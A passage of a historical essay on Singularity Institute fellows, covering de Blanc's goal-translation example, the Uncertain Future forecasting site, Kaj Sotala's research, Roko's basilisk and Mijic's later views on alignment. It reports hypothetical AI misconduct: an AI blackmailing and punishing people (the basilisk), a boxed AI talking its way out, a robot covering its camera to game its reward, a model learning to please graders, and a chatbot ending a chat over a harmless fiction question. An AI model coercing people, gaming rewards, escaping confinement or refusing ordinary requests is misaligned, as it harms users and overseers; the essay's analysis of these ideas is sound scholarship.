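De Blanc's own example is much smaller. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

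His method matches each place in the new model to one or more places in the old one, giving each match a probability, and also matches the old places to the new. A good match lets the agent predict the result of a move in either model by translating its position into the other model, making the move there and translating back. It should also let the agent predict what it will see. A program started with random matches and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced the matches in the table. The last column applies them to a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four old places.

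| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the obvious answer that the agent should still go to the right end. The other goal concerns the old third place, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and the method picks the one next to the right end. If the designer had put something valuable in the third place from the left, the agent would now miss it, because the method preserves the structure of the model, which does not contain the designer's reasons.

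De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. He wanted to draw attention to the problem and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes. He thanked Rayhawk for extensive criticism and Roko Mijic for discussing the ideas with him in 2009.

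Wyeth and Hutter share de Blanc's dissatisfaction with rewards, because an agent that maximises them might seek power at its creators' expense. But they define utility over the agent's history of actions and perceptions, so they do not have to translate goals between models of the world. It is unclear whether anyone has used his matching method since.

### The Uncertain Future

Rayhawk's best-documented work was on forecasting. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) criticized the best-known futurists for concentrating on a single scenario. A detailed story is easy to believe because it is easy to picture, but each added detail makes it less likely. If a story has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. A government that plans only for that story will probably be surprised. They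 thought extending past trends was not much safer, because the conditions behind a trend can change.

Their alternative was The Uncertain Future, a website that turned a user's estimates into a forecast. It split the question of when human-level AI would arrive into parts. Users estimated how long computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate, how much computing power it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war was. For each part, they assigned probabilities to a range of possibilities, and they could consult experts' estimates first. The program combined the answers to calculate the chances of different futures, running each one until human-level AI, a catastrophe or 2070, whichever came first.

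Most of the questions used a log-normal distribution, which suits uncertainty about orders of magnitude, such as whether a model of the brain would need ten or a thousand times as much computing power as existing machines have. The developers also defended using probabilities for technologies that nobody had built in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They pointed out that people crossing a road look out for cars and not for falling anvils, even though they have no statistics on anvils.

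The developers admitted that treating a user's uncertainties as independent was unrealistic. Suppose that powerful enough hardware and good enough brain scanning each have a 10% chance of arriving early. If the two are independent, the chance that both arrive early is 1%. If both depend on the general pace of technology, it could be as high as 10%. The site could therefore give too little probability to very early AI and to a long stagnation. The developers also warned that users who started from the default answers, which were experts' estimates, would probably adjust them too little, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen.

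For these reasons, the site was probably more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for predicting a date. Two people whose forecasts differed by decades could compare their answers and find that they disagreed only about, for example, the brain's computing power. Some of the site's questions are now outdated. It distinguished AI that copies the brain from AI that programmers design using a theory of intelligence, but today's models, which developers train on vast amounts of data, fit neither description well.

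The fellowship contributed little to the site. Rayhawk, Salamon and five others did most of the work in the summer of 2008, according to *Uncertain Future*, the Singularity Institute's notes accompanying the code. The institute announced the site's release in December 2009. The paper, which they presented in July 2009 at the same conference in Spain as Shulman's on arms races, lists Tom McCabe and Rolf Nelson as Visiting Fellows but lists Rayhawk, Salamon and Anissimov under the institute itself. This supports the view that Rayhawk was a resident researcher. He also wrote a 2010 introduction to AI risk with Yudkowsky and five others.

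AI forecasters now often publish probabilities instead of single dates. This is weak evidence that the site influenced them, because many other kinds of forecaster were already publishing probabilities in 2009, as Rayhawk and colleagues noted.

Rayhawk's last known work at SIAI was with de Blanc, on the survey of general AI and the conference demos that followed it. Karnofsky's notes are the only evidence of the survey found so far, and it is unclear whether the two men finished it.

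## Kaj Sotala, Roko Mijic and less well-known fellows

Most fellows published less than de Blanc or Rayhawk, and some published nothing, so their own accounts are the best evidence of what they did. The most complete is the 2010 travel diary of Kaj Sotala, who studied cognitive science at the University of Helsinki.

### A stay in 2010

Mike Blume told Sotala that he liked the house's new points system for comparing projects but had not used it because he was working for a start-up. It is unclear whether the points changed what anyone chose to do.

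Some useful work would have been hard to score. Yudkowsky was writing a book on rationality, and it was going slowly without the comments he used to get on his blog posts. One Monday he came to the house to try writing with people watching. Sotala sat with him then and again on Wednesday, when Yudkowsky wrote more of the book than on any previous day. Sotala went back on Friday.

Blume preferred the house to living alone because somebody there usually knew about whatever he wanted to learn, and one person could cook for ten. Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, compared the place to a university. It had the conversation and a good library, but no assigned work.

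### Sotala's research

SIAI hired Sotala in 2012 as a full-time Research Fellow based in Helsinki, according to MIRI. He had already co-written two papers that year, one on the advantages digital minds would have over human ones and one on how people might join their minds together.

Sotala's best-known project from that time was a study of AI predictions with Stuart Armstrong, who also wrote about arms races with Shulman. Other SIAI researchers had collected the predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala kept 257 of them. These included philosophical claims, such as that a computer can't think without a body, so only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

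Few of the 95 predictions had a date in a convenient form. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer from a group of experts. A prediction of "between 2020 and 2040" would count as 2030. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

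Armstrong and Sotala tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the suspicion that people predict that AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If that were true, older people would give nearer dates. They found no such pattern. Over a third of the predictors expected AI in 16 to 25 years, whatever their age. This range may be popular because it is close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to check the forecasts soon.

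Sotala turned next to what people could do about the risk. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the existing proposals. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. They sorted the proposals by where the protection would come from:

- Society could regulate AI research, give it up, or improve human abilities to keep pace.
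- Developers could constrain an AI from outside, for example by confining it to a computer with no access to the internet.
- Developers could design the AI itself to be safe, for example by having it learn human values or only answer questions.

The second approach depends on the AI being unable to defeat its restraints, and the AI-box game in which Shulman released Yudkowsky is a small warning that it might. The third would matter most for an AI more capable than the people controlling it, but is also the hardest to test. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think one proposal would be enough.

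Sotala then wrote *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) with Lukas Gloor. A suffering risk, or "s-risk", is a risk of severe suffering on an enormous scale. An advanced AI could stop others from causing such suffering, or cause it itself, for instance by running vast numbers of simulations whose inhabitants can feel pain. Humanity could survive such a future, so work that aims only to prevent extinction might overlook it. Sotala and Gloor argued that s-risks are about as serious and as likely as extinction, and that people with very different values have reason to prevent them.

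Their claim about shared interests is stronger than their claim about probability. Almost nobody wants a future full of torment, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is. Some safeguards could still be worthwhile if they make the worst failures less terrible with little effort.

On his personal blog, xuenay, Sotala also discussed how many powerful AIs there might be. He called a single project far ahead of all others the "classic AI risk scenario", but he thought such a lead was unlikely to last because of fierce competition. His forecast has been good so far. The danger remains, however, because competition gives developers a reason to take less care, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race.

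### Sotala's writing on the mind

Sotala remained interested in joined minds after the 2012 paper. On xuenay, he reviewed *Mindmelding*, a book in which the philosopher William Hirstein argues that one person could directly experience another's conscious states if their brains were connected in the right way.

He has also defended the idea that consciousness could depend on computation. One objection is that anyone with a clever enough code can read any computation into any complicated process, so a waterfall might "play chess". In an Effective Altruism Forum comment, Sotala quoted a reply from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. If translating the splashes into chess moves takes a program that could play chess by itself, the waterfall has contributed nothing. He applied the same test to systems that supposedly carry out the functions of consciousness. The reply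 deals with the waterfall objection but leaves open whether the right computation would be enough to make anything conscious.

In 2019 Sotala began publishing *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a LessWrong series that draws on neuroscience and psychotherapy to describe a person as a collection of partly independent parts. One part may want to finish an essay while another avoids it for fear of criticism, so finding out what the second part is afraid of may help more than using more willpower.

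Sotala also began writing about chatbots. In December 2024 he argued that a person can validly feel seen and validated by one, and asked readers for the strongest arguments that very advanced AI was close. The following month he described how he used language models.

Kaj Sotala used to do research for MIRI and what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to his AI Alignment Forum profile. He now makes his living as an emotion coach and Substack writer. He still comments on AI safety, and was amused when Anthropic's model Claude Opus ended a chat after he asked how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets.

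### Roko's basilisk

Roko Mijic, who reportedly took part in the fellowship, is best known for a LessWrong post of 23 July 2010, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Readers later named its argument "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just learning about it would supposedly put them in danger.

The argument relies on a dispute about rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* gives an example in which each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

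Suppose someone plays against an exact copy of herself. Under causal decision theory, the standard theory among specialists, she considers only what her choice will cause. Defecting earns her $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if it defects, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and they get $1 each. Under Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory", she should cooperate because the two choices will match, and each gets $10.

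Mijic applied this kind of reasoning to agents who live at different times:

1. If two agents understand each other's reasoning well enough, they can coordinate without ever meeting, even if one exists long before the other.
2. The later agent could use the same link to make a threat. It could have a policy of punishing the earlier agent for not helping it, and the earlier agent, foreseeing this, might obey.
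3. An AI that pursued humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, the goal that Tarleton defended that year, would want people to create it as soon as possible.
4. It might therefore punish people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had considered this argument would be the likeliest targets, because they could best predict what the AI would do.
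5. Nobody should build an AI with that goal and that way of reasoning.

Mijic meant the argument as an objection to Yudkowsky's plan, though people often retell it as a demand for donations to AI research. When a commenter said that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates, Mijic replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted designers to choose a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce the risk.

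Yudkowsky called Mijic an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic. Mijic had reported that someone at SIAI was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky wanted to spare other readers. He also wrote that such blackmailers could have a reason to carry out a threat only if someone thought about them in enough detail.

In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never thought Mijic's original argument was right. He had feared that somebody might find a version that worked, and saw no benefit to readers that would justify even a small risk. He also accepted that shouting at Mijic had been foolish.

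The ban lasted about five years and made the argument famous. Most LessWrong commenters had rejected the argument, but outsiders took the deletion as proof that the commenters believed it, and the ban stopped the commenters from explaining otherwise. A researcher who had discussed related problems with Mijic in Oxford thought the deletion led more people to read the argument. Yudkowsky's rule against publishing ideas that can only do harm is sensible, but he applied it after publication, when deletion was bound to attract attention.

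### Why the threat fails

Most critics begin by arguing that the AI, once it exists, has no incentive to punish people for what they did earlier, because doing so uses up resources and cannot change the past. This argument is decisive under causal decision theory, but less so under the theories Mijic had in mind, in which an agent may keep a promise to its own disadvantage because others could foresee that it would.

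But an agent that can keep promises can also refuse threats. Blackmail works only if victims give in, so a person who would ignore it gives the blackmailer no reason to try. Yudkowsky has given a numerical example in another context. Two people must agree how to split $10 or get nothing, and one of them demands $6. If the other considers $5 fair, she can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $5 (6 × 5/6 = 5) and would have done better to ask for $5.

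Nobody has turned this into a complete theory of which offers to accept and which threats to ignore, but according to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that timeless decision theory or its successors give in to blackmail.

Ideally for the AI, people would believe the threat and obey, and it would then not bother to punish anyone who refused. To take the threat seriously, a person would have to know the AI's reasoning well enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even on purpose. This lack of knowledge is the best reason not to worry, because it applies whichever decision theory is correct.

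Yudkowsky also rejected Mijic's description of the AI. Torture and blackmail go against what most people value, so an AI that had correctly worked out humanity's considered wishes would not use them. That is a fair answer to Mijic's fourth step, but it assumes the AI has got those wishes right.

The anthropologist Beth Singler compared the argument with Pascal's wager in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because belief requires little sacrifice and hell would be infinitely bad. In both arguments, a small sacrifice might avert an enormous punishment. But another god might punish believers, and another AI might punish people who gave in to threats. Unless there is a reason to expect one god or AI rather than another, the imagined punishments don't help anyone decide what to do.

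### Mijic's later views on AI

Mijic still writes about AI but now rejects much of what he once believed about it. Marginal Revolution's *Roko on AI risk* (2025) reprints a tweet in which he described himself as an early follower of Yudkowsky's movement and said the movement was wrong about all its core claims on AI risk.

Yudkowsky and others had expected AI to think in ways completely alien to people, and to understand human values only once it was too powerful to correct. Mijic answered that developers built large language models first because human writing was abundant, so these models are not very alien and learned about human values before they surpassed human abilities. He is right that this order surprised many people, but an AI can understand what people value without caring about it.

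He also dismissed the fear that an AI in somebody's basement could improve itself into a superintelligence overnight. He argued that gains from data and computing power typically grow with their logarithm. If a model gains one point whenever its developers use ten times as much computing power, six points would take a million times as much, which no basement could supply. A large company with its own data centres is a different case. The logarithmic relationship also leaves open how far AI researchers could improve the algorithms themselves, and Shulman's argument depends on those improvements.

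Mijic was equally confident about training. He argued that it favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, so a model is unlikely to learn a rule that makes it behave well only until its release. He also argued that a model cannot stop developers from changing its internal settings when it misbehaves. Both points are reasonable, but a bad rule may be simple too. "Please whoever is grading" could fit the training examples as well as "be honest" does, and developers can correct only the misbehaviour they notice.

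He thought that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, was not becoming harder relative to building the AI, though he wanted more data. He took companies' much larger spending on capabilities as a sign that alignment was the easier part, but they might also spend more on capabilities because customers pay for them. He marked his answers as pending on whether people must get decision theory right before they build AI and whether developers can stop users from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards.

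The podcaster Liron Shapira, who disagrees with Mijic, summarised his position in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (March 2025). Mijic thinks that alignment is easy but that the chaos and fighting around the creation of superintelligence could soon destroy humanity. He also thinks the danger without AI is even greater, so in his view stopping AI development would only exchange one risk for a larger one. The argument therefore needs strong evidence that civilisation is in such danger without AI, a claim that is much harder to test than his claims about language models.

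Mijic distinguishes technical alignment from "goalcraft", the question of which goals an AI should have. Writing as Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, he suggested using AI to build much better ways of combining people's preferences, such as coherent extrapolated volition. The suggestion need not contradict his 2010 post if the system cannot use threats. One reader objected that the first team to build a very capable AI would never choose such a goal and would want the AI to follow the team's instructions.

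### Blume, Jonsson, Colthurst, Shovelain and Helm

Mike Blume left his physics doctorate because he no longer thought it was the best way to reduce existential risk. Anna Salamon had told him that, with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions for certain. The arithmetic is right, but few people could know their own chance was anywhere near that high. At the house he set up a private copy of LessWrong for discussing projects and a network for people working elsewhere. He then helped fellow volunteer Rolf Nelson build Honest AI, a website of favourable and critical reviews of popular science books, to gain programming experience. He hoped to get a paid programming job and use it to support other volunteers. It is unclear whether he got such a job.

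Henrik Jonsson, Shulman's co-author, was probably the Swedish developer at the 2009 summer programme who worried that he would not be talented enough to contribute but ended up working on papers, the Singularity Summit's website and The Uncertain Future. Jonsson reportedly took a software job partly so that he could donate, but the evidence for this is thin.

During his month in the program in 2010, Thomas Colthurst taught someone to program in C, helped with a grant application and the Summit, proofread other people's work, and drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI. The law, which comes from economics, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. For example, low unemployment may go with high inflation until a central bank tries to create jobs by raising inflation. Similarly, if designers reward a cleaning robot for how little dirt its camera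 sees, a weak robot will clean the floor, but a more capable one might cover the camera. Colthurst argued that the problem would matter more as AI became more powerful. It is now a common concern in AI safety, though there is no sign that his draft influenced anyone.

Justin Shovelain, who was still in SIAI's circle in early 2011, later helped found Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk and AI. It is much less clear what he worked on at SIAI.

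Louie Helm rose further within the organisation than the other four. After taking over the house's computers, he defended SIAI in an online dispute with Karnofsky, who marked down estimates of a charity's impact that seemed too good to be true. Helm objected that this would hide any charity that was far better than the rest. Karnofsky replied that enough evidence could still persuade him, which is reasonable, but such evidence is hard to produce for a charity that aims to prevent a catastrophe. Helm became deputy director under Luke Muehlhauser, and MIRI thanked him for his research in September 2012. That year he and Muehlhauser published a paper on machine ethics, in which they shared the worry of Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton about machines that follow a moral theory exactly.
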